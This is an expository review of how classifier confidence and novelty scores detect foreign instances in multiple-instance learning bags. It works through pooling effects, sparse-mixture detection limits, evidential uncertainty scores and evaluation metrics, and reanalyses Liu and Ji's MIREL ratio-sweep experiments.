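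In experiments on wholly foreign bags, confidence was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than on familiar bags. Le Bescond and colleagues used the probability of an attention model's predicted label as the confidence score. For a digit model tested on clothing, the AUROC for detecting foreign bags by their low confidence was 0.92, so confidence was usually lower on the foreign bags. For a model trained on lymph node patches and tested on photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.16, so confidence was usually higher on the foreign bags.

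Pooling can undermine methods meant to prevent overconfidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier and proves that confidence can't become arbitrarily high far from the training data. For ReLU networks, the extra class eventually dominates the original ones. But a bag with only a few foreign images may have a pooled list close to those of ordinary bags, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

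*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proves that if scaling up an input drives confidence to 100%, at least one value in the network's second-to-last layer must grow without limit. The paper's method therefore raises an input's novelty score when that layer contains unusually large values. In a mean-pooling model with a linear classifier, that layer is the pooled list. An excess of 50 in one image adds 5 to the pooled value in a bag of ten, but only 0.004 in a bag of 11,753. A check for extreme values would therefore work better before pooling, which is one argument for detectors that score the instances first.

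### How much a bag can reveal

A detector that scores every instance for novelty avoids the classifier's quirks, but chance still limits it. Put the novelty scores on a scale where ordinary instances have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let foreign instances have a mean of d and the same spread. Contamination then moves the bag's mean score from 0 to rd. The mean of K independent instances varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√K, its standard error. Measured in standard errors, the shift is

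r · d · √K

For a bag of ten with one foreign image and d = 2, the shift is 0.1 × 2 × 3.16 = 0.63. For an average slide in the collection used by Liu and Ji, which has 11,753 patches, the shift is 0.01 × 1 × 108.4 = 1.08 when r = 0.01 and d = 1. Both shifts are small, so an alarm on the mean score that goes off for 5% of clean bags catches 16% of the contaminated bags of ten and 29% of the contaminated slides.

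To catch 90% of contaminated bags at the same false-alarm rate, the shift has to be about 2.9 standard errors. The bag of ten would need five foreign images, and the slide would need about 320 foreign patches, or 2.7% of its total. Larger bags make contamination easier to detect when the foreign ratio is fixed but harder when the number m of foreign instances is fixed, because the shift equals m·d/√K standard errors.

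Even the smaller of these shifts, 0.63 standard errors of a single bag's mean, is easy to detect when averaged over many bags. With 1,000 clean bags of ten and 1,000 contaminated ones, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 0.045 in the same units, so the shift is 14 times that standard error.

Malloy, Alfeld and Barford (2015), in *Contamination Estimation via Convex Relaxations*, point out that contaminating data with the same distribution as normal data are undetectable. They ask how small the foreign share could be, given the overall mixture. Suppose an encoder sorts patches into two types, with half of ordinary patches in each, and a contaminated slide has 45% of the first type and 55% of the second. The foreign patches make up 20% of the slide if they are split 25% to 75%, but only 10% if they all belong to the second type. The mixture is the same in both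 cases, so it proves only that at least 10% of the slide is foreign.

Averaging can also hide foreign inputs, because score shifts in opposite directions can cancel. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two novelty scores for one input. If a foreign input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as before. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on the sum catches 5% of such inputs, no better than chance, while testing the scores separately catches about 17%. If both scores rise by 1, testing the sum catches 41% and testing them separately catches 32%. Scores can also cancel across a bag where shoes score high and shirts score low, leaving the mean unchanged even if each is conspicuous.

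### A few strong outliers or many weak ones

An alarm based on the highest instance score responds to very different contamination than one based on the mean score. The table compares the two at a 5% false-alarm rate, under the same assumptions as before.

| Contaminated bag | Caught by the mean | Caught by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images, 1 foreign, d = 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 11,753 patches, 118 foreign, d = 1 | 29% | 8% |
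| 11,753 patches, 10 foreign, d = 5 | 12% | over 99% |

Ten strongly unusual patches shift the mean score too little to stand out from the chance variation of more than 11,000 ordinary patches. The highest score can reveal them, because hardly any ordinary patch scores as high. But it misses the small excess in a hundred mildly unusual patches, because none of them is likely to score above the most extreme ordinary patch.

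Statisticians study this trade-off as the detection of sparse mixtures. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, compare two possibilities. Either all K scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or a small fraction r comes from one with mean d. To describe how hard the problem is, they write the fraction and the shift in terms of K:

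r = K^(−β) and d = √(2q ln K)

A larger β means fewer foreign instances, and a larger q means more unusual ones. Building on results by the statistician Yuri Ingster, they give a detection boundary, the value that q has to exceed:

- q = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- q = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the best test makes almost no errors once K is large enough. Below it, every test eventually becomes as bad as guessing, even one that uses the exact values of r and d. An alarm triggered by the highest score works only when q exceeds the second formula, across the whole range of β, so it is as good as any method when foreign instances are very rare but worse when β is below 3/4.

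On a slide with 11,753 patches, β = 1/2 corresponds to about 108 foreign patches. With 59 foreign patches (r = 0.005), the boundary is at d = 1.1, but a test that uses only the highest score needs d = 1.5. The boundary rises to 2.1 with 12 foreign patches and 3.0 with two or three. These figures are rough because the theory describes the limit of large K, so the boundary means little for a bag of ten. Even on a full slide, foreign patches just above the boundary could still be very hard to detect.

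Higher criticism is a statistic that reaches the boundary without requiring the values of r or d. The idea comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring the excess over chance in standard deviations, which here gives −0.43. Donoho and Jin calculate this excess at many significance levels and take the largest value.

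For a bag, the calculation starts by giving every instance a p-value, the probability that an ordinary instance has a novelty score at least as high. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

HC = max over i of √K · (i/K − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

where i runs over the smaller p-values, usually the lower half. Take a slide with 59 foreign patches at d = 2.5. At the 5% level, one expects 588 significant patches by chance and about 632 with the contamination, an excess of 1.9 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the numbers are 12 and 28, an excess of 4.8. In their review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) found by simulation that a value of about 3.3 is enough for a 5% false-alarm rate, if one ignores p-values below 1/K. The contamination is therefore clear at the 0.1% level but not at the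 5% level, and higher criticism finds the better level automatically.

For weak signals, the best cut-off is 2d rather than d. Few foreign instances score that high, but ordinary ones become rare even faster as the cut-off rises. In another simulation from the review, 0.1% of a million scores were shifted by 2. This moved the mean by only two standard errors, but across 100 repetitions the higher criticism values with the shifted scores were well separated from those without them.

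Novelty scores from a neural network probably don't follow a normal distribution exactly. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. Higher criticism also remains optimal when foreign instances are more common than the sparse range allows, according to earlier results summarized in *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019). The tester has to estimate p-values from a reference set of ordinary instances. The standard estimate, which Magesh and colleagues use, can't go below 1/(n + 1) for a set of n instances, so a reference set of 1,000 patches gives almost no information about the 0.01% level.

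### When instances are not independent

The √K in the shift formula, the table of alarms and the detection boundary all assume independent instances. Ilse and colleagues also define a bag as having no dependency or ordering among its instances, and Liu and Ji note that MIL researchers usually treat instances as independent draws from one distribution. The assumption is roughly true for digit bags because the tester picks the images at random.

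Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so their novelty scores tend to be high or low together. If any two patches have a correlation of c, the slide is worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)c)

independent patches. With K = 11,753 and c = 0.01, that is 99. The shift of 1.08 standard errors then shrinks to 0.10, and an alarm on the mean is hardly better than guessing. More patches don't help much, because the variation they share doesn't average out.

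The plain version of higher criticism can also perform poorly under strong correlation, as shown in work by Peter Hall and Jin cited in Donoho and Jin's review. Hall and Jin developed a version that first transforms the scores using their known correlations, and it works when correlation fades quickly enough with distance. That might suit neighbouring patches that overlap in content, but a stain that darkens the whole slide affects distant patches as much as adjacent ones.

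Subtracting the slide's own average score from every patch removes a shared offset of this kind. Donoho and Jin did something similar with gene data, where the scores didn't have the mean and spread that theory predicted. But the correction also removes whatever the foreign patches added to the mean. Detection must then rely on extreme scores, so it still works for a few strong outliers but loses much of its power against many weak ones.

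Dependence can also help detection, because real contamination is often clustered. If a fold spoils 50 adjacent patches and each shifts by d = 1, the slide's mean moves by only 0.46 standard errors, but the mean of those 50 patches moves by about 7 of its own standard errors if their chance variation is independent. Searching the slide region by region would require a stricter threshold because it involves thousands of comparisons, but a shift of 7 would probably still exceed it. A pooling step that ignores position can't use this clustering, and scattering foreign patches at random removes it from the bag.

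## Which number stands for confidence, and how are its distributions read?

The probability of the predicted label is the most familiar confidence score, but other scores can rank the same bags in the opposite order. Foreign images can leave a model with either no evidence or conflicting evidence about a bag, and the scores treat these two cases very differently.

### Five scores for one prediction

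An ordinary classifier outputs a single list of probabilities, such as 90% for "positive" and 10% for "negative". An evidential model, such as Liu and Ji's model for bags, instead outputs a number α for each class, equal to 1 plus the evidence the model has collected for that class. Together, these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of class probabilities is.

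With two classes, reading α is like judging how a coin is weighted from past flips. An α of (1, 1) means nobody has flipped the coin, so every weighting from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally plausible. After nine heads and nine tails, α is (10, 10), and the coin is probably close to fair. After nine heads and no tails, α is (10, 1), and the coin probably favours heads strongly.

Researchers condense such a prediction into one number in several ways. If α₀ is the sum of all the α's, the average prediction for class i is αᵢ/α₀, and the usual measures are:

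- Maximum probability = max over i of αᵢ/α₀
- Entropy = −Σ (αᵢ/α₀) ln(αᵢ/α₀)
- Expected entropy = Σ (αᵢ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αᵢ + 1)]
- Mutual information = entropy − expected entropy
- Dirichlet strength = α₀

Here ψ is the digamma function. When the α's are whole numbers, the term in square brackets equals 1/(αᵢ + 1) + … + 1/α₀. For (10, 10), the expected entropy is 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20 = 0.669, and for (1, 1) it is 1/2.

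| α | Evidence | Maximum probability | Entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | α₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 2 |
| (10, 10) | conflicting | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 | 20 |
| (10, 1) | one-sided | 0.909 | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.038 | 11 |

Maximum probability and Dirichlet strength are high when the model is confident. The other three measure uncertainty, so negating them gives confidence scores.

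### No evidence and conflicting evidence

Maximum probability and entropy depend only on the average prediction, which is 50% both for the coin that nobody has flipped and for the one with nine heads and nine tails. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, treat these as different kinds of uncertainty. The coin with nine heads and nine tails corresponds to a familiar input that the model can identify as hard to classify, and the unflipped coin corresponds to an unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales trained networks on examples of foreign data so that foreign inputs would produce a flat distribution like (1, 1).

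Expected entropy measures how unpredictable the next flip would be, on average, to someone who knew the coin's weighting. A coin that has landed heads nine times and tails nine times is almost certainly close to fair, so even that person could hardly predict the next flip. A coin that nobody has flipped might be heavily weighted, in which case that person could predict it well. Expected entropy is therefore lower for (1, 1) than for (10, 10), so negative expected entropy, used as a confidence score, is higher for the model with no evidence than for the model with conflicting evidence.

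This can reverse the result of a contaminated-bag test. Suppose a sloppily written 4 gives the model conflicting evidence about a bag, with α at (10, 10), and replacing digits with clothing removes that evidence and lowers α to (1, 1). Negative expected entropy rises from −0.669 to −0.500, which looks like a gain in confidence, but Dirichlet strength falls from 20 to 2. In a clear bag where α goes from (10, 1) to (1, 1), both scores fall. A sweep over a mixture of clear and ambiguous bags could therefore show a weak response in negative expected entropy, because the rises and falls partly cancel, and a strong response in Dirichlet strength.

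Dirichlet strength can also miss contamination. If the clothing adds evidence for the other class, α might go from (10, 1) to (10, 10). Dirichlet strength then rises from 11 to 20, although the maximum probability drops from 91% to 50%. Mutual information also falls slightly, so the contaminated bag appears more familiar by both measures.

### Ensembles and ordinary networks

An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, also gives a range of predictions. The tester averages the members' probabilities, computes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the expected entropy, which is the average of the members' own entropies. The difference is again the mutual information. If one member gives a bag a 95% chance of being positive and another gives it 5%, their average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693. Each member has an entropy of only 0.199, so the mutual information is 0.495. If both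 members give 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero.

In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) applied this split to slides with five MIL models, each using a different pretrained encoder. They also trained the models to agree, and proved that this lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. If the models learn to agree about foreign slides as well, mutual information may become less useful for finding foreign tissue. The paper's uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can remain high when every model is unsure.

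A single ordinary network has one list of probabilities, so its mutual information is zero and its expected entropy is plain entropy. With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the maximum probability rises from 50% to 100%. Entropy and maximum probability therefore rank an ordinary network's bags in the same order of confidence, and the choice between them can't affect AUROC.

The choice affects comparisons between an ordinary network and an evidential one. When the average prediction is 50%, the ordinary network's negative expected entropy is always −0.693, while the evidential model's is −0.500 if it has no evidence and −0.669 if α is (10, 10). Curves for the two kinds of model can therefore show slightly different quantities on the same axis, labelled "negative expected entropy". Liu and Ji used this score for their main plots, but their AUROC tables for foreign bags use maximum probability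 for ordinary models and Dirichlet strength for evidential ones. A difference between the two kinds of model in those tables may come partly from the score.

### Which score suits the test

In *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score matters by changing only the score and keeping the trained models fixed. For an ensemble trained on everyday photographs, mutual information separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.948, while a score that measures only disagreement about the most likely label reached 0.877. For another method, called DARE, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.929 to 0.618. The alternative score is exactly zero whenever all predictions favour the same label, which happened for most familiar and most foreign images. It would probably do even worse on bags with a single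 foreign image, where the other nine images keep the most likely label from changing.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) likewise found mutual information best at detecting foreign images, but argues that no score is best for every purpose. It recommends a measure of total uncertainty for catching mistaken labels, since a familiar but ambiguous input can also lead to a mistake. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports the same division, with maximum probability better for ordinary mistakes and mutual information for foreign data.

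*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether expected entropy properly captures uncertainty in the data and whether mutual information properly captures uncertainty in the model. For a ratio sweep, it seems safest to choose the main score before seeing the results and publish the others beside it, so readers can see if confidence falls with the ratio in one score and rises in another.

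### Reading one curve per ratio

Liu and Ji plotted their sweeps as cumulative curves, one for each ratio, with the confidence score on the horizontal axis. A curve's height at a given score is the share of bags at or below that score, so every curve climbs from 0 to 1. If contamination lowers confidence, more bags have low scores, and the curve moves up and to the left. The plots are easy to misread because the higher curve belongs to the less confident bags.

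Each curve's height at the alarm threshold is the share of bags that set off the alarm. The score at which a curve's height is 0.5 is the median. When one curve lies above the other throughout, the area between them equals the difference between the average scores.

The cumulative curves cross when contamination raises the model's confidence on some bags and lowers it on others. Suppose clean bags have scores spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, while half of the contaminated bags score between 0.6 and 0.7 and half between 0.9 and 1. The contaminated curve starts above the clean one and ends below it. AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as for a useless score, but flagging bags that score below 0.7 catches half of the contaminated bags with no false alarms. Such crossings are another reason to plot contaminated and clean bags separately.

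A steep step means many bags have nearly the same score. A confident ordinary network often has a step near the right edge simply because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Plotting the raw score would spread these bags out without changing their order. A step near −0.5 in an evidential model's curve for negative expected entropy could come from bags with almost no evidence.

A flat stretch between two rises means the scores form two groups, or modes, with few bags in between. The height of the flat stretch is the share of bags in the less confident group. If the curve for r = 0.1 flattens at 0.3, about 30% of bags lost a lot of confidence and the rest lost little. Max pooling could produce this pattern, since it tends to change a bag's confidence abruptly.

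The curves don't show how any particular bag's score changed. Suppose half of the clean bags score 0.7 and half score 0.9, and contamination swaps their scores. Every bag's confidence changes by 0.2, but the curve stays the same. A histogram of each bag's change in score would show this. Most confidence scores also leave out the predicted label, so a bag that goes from 95% "positive" to 95% "negative" keeps the same score.

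Small gaps between curves may be due to chance. With 1,000 separate bags per ratio, a curve's height has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when the height is near 0.5 and 0.7 points when it is near 0.05.

### From curves to numbers

AUROC summarizes how far a contaminated curve has moved from the clean one. It is the fraction of all pairs of one clean and one contaminated bag in which the clean bag has the higher confidence. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) specifies that ties count as half. If three clean bags score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and three contaminated ones score 0.92, 0.80 and 0.70, the clean bag scores higher in five of the nine pairs and ties in one, so AUROC is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

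The flag rate is the share of bags whose confidence falls below a fixed threshold. The tester chooses the threshold on clean bags, for example so that 5% of them fall below it, and uses the same threshold at every ratio. Choosing a new threshold for each ratio would overstate how well the model would work in practice, since an operator doesn't know how contaminated the next bag is.

The table gives both numbers for the earlier mean-pooling example, where raw scores average −4 for ordinary images and +2 for foreign ones. At each ratio, the bags' raw scores have a standard deviation of 1. Confidence is the maximum probability.

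| r | AUROC against r = 0 | Flag rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 64% |

At r = 0.3, the AUROC is 0.90, but the alarm still misses 44% of the contaminated bags. This miss rate is the FPR95, the share of foreign cases accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It treats familiar cases as the positives. Some papers instead treat foreign cases as the positives, so their "false positives" are familiar cases that set off the alarm. Readers comparing published figures need to check which definition each paper uses.

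A tester can summarize the sweep with the smallest ratio that reaches a required flag rate. Among the ratios in the table, that is 0.5 for a required rate of 80% and 0.3 for 50%. But at r = 1 the flag rate falls to 64%, because the model has become fairly confident in the opposite label. At the 80% requirement, the claim that the model "detects contamination from r = 0.5" would be wrong for wholly foreign bags, so the tester should also give the ratio at which detection fails again.

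AUROC doesn't show how much room there is for choosing a threshold, as *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out. Suppose every clean bag scores above 0.80. AUROC is 1 whether the contaminated bags all score 0.79 or all score 0.40. But if a new scanner raises every score by 0.02, an alarm that flags scores below 0.80 would miss all the contaminated bags in the first case, because they would now score 0.81, and still catch them all in the second.

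The threshold is also less reliable when fewer clean bags are available to set it. With 100 clean bags, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms has a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9% in nine out of ten cases. With 1,000, the true rate is mostly between 4% and 6%. Magesh and colleagues stress that the usual guarantee holds only on average over all possible reference sets. They developed a stricter procedure that, if the reference set is large enough, keeps the false-alarm rate for that particular set below the target with high probability. Slide collections are often too small for this. For example, the lymph node collection that Liu and Ji used has 129 test slides.

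The detection rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on the foreign source. Magesh and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% and tested a score called energy, which combines a network's raw outputs. On one network trained on everyday photographs, the score detected 42% of house-number images and 97% of images from a collection of scenes.

### A trend test for paired bags

A nested sweep tests the same bags at every ratio, but AUROC and flag rates don't use this pairing. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across bags and contamination lowers every score by 0.01, AUROC is only 0.53, even though confidence falls for every bag.

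A trend test over paired bags can detect such small but consistent changes. At each ratio, the tester subtracts the sham bag's score from the contaminated bag's score. For each bag, the tester fits a straight line to these differences, then counts how many lines slope downwards. If clothing affects the model in the same way as fresh digits, about 500 of 1,000 lines should slope downwards, with a standard deviation of 16. A count of 560 would be 3.8 standard deviations above the expected 500, which is strong evidence that the model responds to clothing.

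The test can miss a response that reverses, because the fitted lines may be nearly flat when confidence falls in the first half of the sweep and recovers in the second. The tester should therefore look at the average difference at each ratio as well. The count also covers only one training run.

### Scores of single instances

Some models also give each instance its own confidence score. If a tester pools the instance scores from all contaminated bags and computes AUROC against the pooled scores from clean bags, the result will look poor at low ratios even if the model is very good at recognizing foreign instances.

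Let A be the AUROC for purely foreign instances against ordinary ones. Draw one instance at random from the clean group and one from the contaminated group. With probability 1 − r, the second is an ordinary instance, and the clean one has a 0.5 chance of the higher score. With probability r, it is foreign, and that chance is A. Therefore

AUROC = 0.5(1 − r) + r·A

With r = 0.1 and A = 0.95, the formula gives 0.45 + 0.095 = 0.545. Even a perfect instance score would reach only 0.55. The formula assumes that an instance's score doesn't depend on the rest of its bag and that the remaining ordinary instances are typical. Random replacement ensures the second assumption holds on average.

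*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses a more general version and credits it to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). It allows both groups to be mixtures. If a share r′ of the supposedly clean instances is also foreign, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (r − r′)(A − 0.5)

This could easily happen with slides, because "clean" ones may contain folds or blurred areas that nobody noticed. If 2% of the patches in clean slides are as foreign as the inserted ones, the AUROC in the example drops from 0.545 to 0.536.

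A tester can also solve the first formula for A, which gives A = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5)/r. But dividing by r magnifies errors, so at r = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the measured AUROC becomes an error of 0.1 in A. When the tester knows which instances are foreign, it's better to compare those directly with ordinary ones.

The formula doesn't apply to scores for whole bags, because a bag's score combines many instances. If ordinary and foreign novelty scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, A = 0.95 means their averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores in each bag of ten gives a bag-level AUROC of about 0.70 at r = 0.1. For a slide with 11,753 independent patches, the AUROC would be almost 1. So the same instance score can give an AUROC of 0.545, 0.70 or almost 1 at the same ratio, depending on whether the tester compares single instances, bags of ten or whole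 slides.

### Ratio and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all bags that are contaminated, whereas the ratio r describes a single bag. A laboratory could have heavy contamination on very few slides, or a trace of foreign tissue on nearly every slide. The ratio affects how likely a contaminated bag is to trigger an alarm, and prevalence affects how likely it is that an alarm is correct.

Suppose 1% of bags are contaminated, and a detector flags 95% of contaminated bags and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 bags, it flags 95 of the 100 contaminated bags and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged bags that are contaminated, is 95 out of 590, or 16%. If half of all bags were contaminated, the same detector would have a precision of 95%.

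Experiments usually resemble the second situation. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that testers typically use equal numbers of familiar and foreign cases, and warns that AUROC can mislead when the numbers differ. AUROC doesn't change with prevalence, so it can be high even when most alarms would be false. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends precision–recall curves when foreign cases are rare. These plot precision against the share of foreign cases caught, but the test set has to contain foreign cases at a realistic rate, or the tester has to reweight it.

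An alarm is less likely to be right when the foreign share and the prevalence of contaminated bags are both low. If the foreign share is so small that the alarm catches only 16% of contaminated bags, then at 1% prevalence and a 5% false-alarm rate, 16 out of 511 alarms are right, about 3%. Even with 95% detection at the same prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.96% for half of the alarms to be right. A reference set of 100 clean bags is slightly too small to set that threshold reliably, since the smallest p-value it can give is 1/101, or 0.99%.

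## What did the ratio sweeps find?

Published ratio sweeps are rare. Liu and Ji ran the main ones in 2024, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or extended them. Irmakci and colleagues also varied the amount of foreign material, but they added tissue to real slides and mainly studied how the model's predictions changed. Most evidence on how confidence relates to the foreign share therefore comes from one set of experiments on small bags of digits and everyday photographs.

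### The experiments

Liu and Ji compared ordinary MIL models with versions trained by their method, Multi-Instance Residual Evidential Learning (MIREL). The digit models learned from 500 bags of about ten images each and were tested on 1,000 bags. The sweeps used images of clothing or Japanese characters as the foreign instances, apparently at ratios from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

A second version used CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of vehicles and animals. A bag was positive if it contained a truck. The foreign images were photographs of house numbers or of textures. This version had 6,000 training bags and 2,000 test bags.

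The guide to Liu and Ji's released code, *MIREL* (liupei101, 2024), covers training but not how instances were replaced, so it doesn't show whether the 9s and trucks were protected from replacement. The sweeps also had no sham control.

### How MIREL works

MIREL builds on an existing MIL model that has an encoder f, a pooling step and a classifier g. It changes the model's output and adds a second branch that evaluates single instances.

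**Evidence for the bag.** The classifier has one raw output, o, for each class. MIREL takes the exponential of each output and treats the result as evidence:

αᵢ = exp(oᵢ) + 1

Outputs of 2.2 for "positive" and −3 for "negative" give an α of about (10, 1), like the coin with nine heads and no tails. If both outputs are zero, α is (2, 2). The evidence is close to zero only if both outputs are strongly negative.

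Training rewards evidence for the correct label and penalizes evidence for the wrong one. Other terms discourage excessive evidence and keep the model from converging to zero evidence. Unlike Malinin and Gales, Liu and Ji used no foreign images in training, so nothing directly teaches the model to output little evidence for a foreign image such as a shoe.

**A score for each instance.** To judge a single image x, MIREL skips the pooling step and passes the encoder's list straight to the classifier:

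T(x) = g(f(x))

If a bag holds ten copies of the same image, mean, max and attention pooling all return the list for that image, so the bag's score is T(x). The bag also has the same label as the image, since it is positive only if the image is a 9. A model that labelled every possible bag correctly would therefore label every image correctly.

Earlier attention models often used an instance's attention weight as a stand-in for its label. But the weights in a bag sum to 1, so five 9s in the same bag have to split that total, and each may look unimportant. In Liu and Ji's tests, attention weights labeled 75% of digits correctly, while T labeled 87% correctly.

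**A learned correction.** The classifier learned from pooled lists, and the list for a single image may look unusual to it. MIREL therefore trains a small extra network, r_π, to correct T:

R(x) = T(x) + r_π(f(x))

In practice, the correction can be at most as large as T. If T outputs 3 and the correction is −1.5, R is 1.5 and the evidence falls from 20 to 4.5. R has an output for each class, so every instance gets its own Dirichlet distribution.

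MIREL trains without instance labels. Every image in a negative bag is negative, so MIREL can train on each one directly. In a positive bag, it uses T to estimate how likely each image is to be a 9, and turns these estimates into weights that sum to 1. It then adds up the weighted evidence and trains the total towards "positive". For example, if two images have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and evidence of 20 and 1 for "positive", the total is 18.1. The likely 9 contributes 18 of this, so the other image has little influence.

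On digits, this instance training also adjusts the encoder that the bag model shares, so a method for judging single images can change the confidence for whole bags.

### The curves for digit bags

Liu and Ji plotted curves of negative expected entropy for bags with different shares of clothing. The curves hardly separated with ABMIL, the ordinary attention model of Ilse and colleagues, but spread out with MIREL. The same happened with Japanese characters.

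The study does not report an AUROC or flag rate for any individual ratio, so it does not show at what ratio the model starts to respond or how many bags an alarm would catch at r = 0.1.

The plots may also exaggerate the contrast between the two models. At r = 1, the ordinary model responded clearly, and its confidence separated clothing bags from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Two curves can lie close together despite such an AUROC if confidence is near 100% for almost every bag. For example, a clean bag with 99.99% confidence and a clothing bag with 99% would have negative expected entropies of −0.001 and −0.056. That gap is barely visible on an axis from −0.8 to 0, but AUROC still counts the pair as correctly ordered. MIREL discourages excessive evidence, which probably keeps more of its scores away from the edge of the plot and makes their differences easier to see.

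Liu and Ji also tried DSMIL, a model that finds the highest-scoring instance and weights the others by their similarity to it. When the foreign instances were clothing, ordinary DSMIL was often overconfident and didn't respond to abnormal bags, while the MIREL version did better. Liu and Ji then report "no obvious change" in confidence across ratios for either version, without naming the foreign set. They presumably mean Japanese characters, since the statement would contradict their clothing result. This reading fits the results for wholly foreign bags, where MIREL raised DSMIL's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.87 on clothing but only from 0.61 to 0.62 on characters.

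### How much of the response is to novelty?

Without a sham control, we can't rule out that part of the spread in MIREL's curves comes from the loss of 9s. The ordinary model's curves barely changed under the same kind of replacement, but MIREL might be more sensitive to the number of 9s.

For wholly foreign bags, a simple calculation limits how much lost 9s can explain. Half of the clean test bags are negative. A model that treated clothing exactly like ordinary digits other than 9 would score clothing bags like negative bags. Even if it were more confident about every positive bag, its AUROC would be

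0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

An AUROC clearly above 0.75 therefore means the model is responding at least partly to the clothing itself. The missing 9s could explain a lower AUROC, though the model might still be responding to the clothing.

| Model | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, MIREL | Characters, ordinary | Characters, MIREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
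| Max pooling | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DSMIL | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ABMIL | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

On Japanese characters, only ABMIL with MIREL exceeded 0.75. The other models probably mostly treated the characters as digits other than 9.

MIREL raised the AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons. Liu and Ji report an average gain of 7.0 percentage points, but that figure covers only the seven improvements. The average is 5.9 points with the one decline included.

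Evidential outputs alone barely helped ABMIL on digits. They changed its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 on clothing and from 0.74 to 0.73 on characters. Most of the gain came after Liu and Ji added instance training. One plausible reason is that a negative bag gives each of its images a correct label, so the encoder gets about ten labelled examples instead of one. The weighting in positive bags seems less important for bag-level detection. When Liu and Ji instead labelled every image in a positive bag "positive", the AUROCs were still 0.91 and 0.77.

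MIREL's gain on characters disappeared with gated attention, a slightly different attention mechanism. It scored only 0.71 on characters, below the ordinary model's 0.74, though it reached 0.94 on clothing.

MC Dropout, a much simpler method, came close to MIREL. It repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off each time, then averages the results. It reached 0.90 on clothing and 0.78 on characters, and with only five training runs per method, chance could plausibly explain the gaps between it and MIREL. Liu and Ji plotted no sweep for MC Dropout, so we don't know whether its curves would also have spread out.

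### Single images and mixed bags

MIREL also recognized single foreign images better than ordinary ABMIL did, raising the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.78 for clothing and from 0.53 to 0.67 for characters. Ordinary ABMIL's scores came from its attention weights, which were not designed to detect novelty.

The 0.78 allows a rough estimate of the missing figures for each ratio. If the image scores were independent and normally distributed, averaging them over a bag of ten would give an AUROC of 0.60 at r = 0.1, 0.89 at r = 0.5 and 0.99 at r = 1. The bag model reached only 0.93 at r = 1, so these estimates are probably optimistic, though the bag model doesn't average these scores. Real averages would also vary more, because the share of 9s differs widely between bags and may affect them. At r = 0.1, where one image in ten shows clothing, MIREL is unlikely to pick out individual bags reliably.

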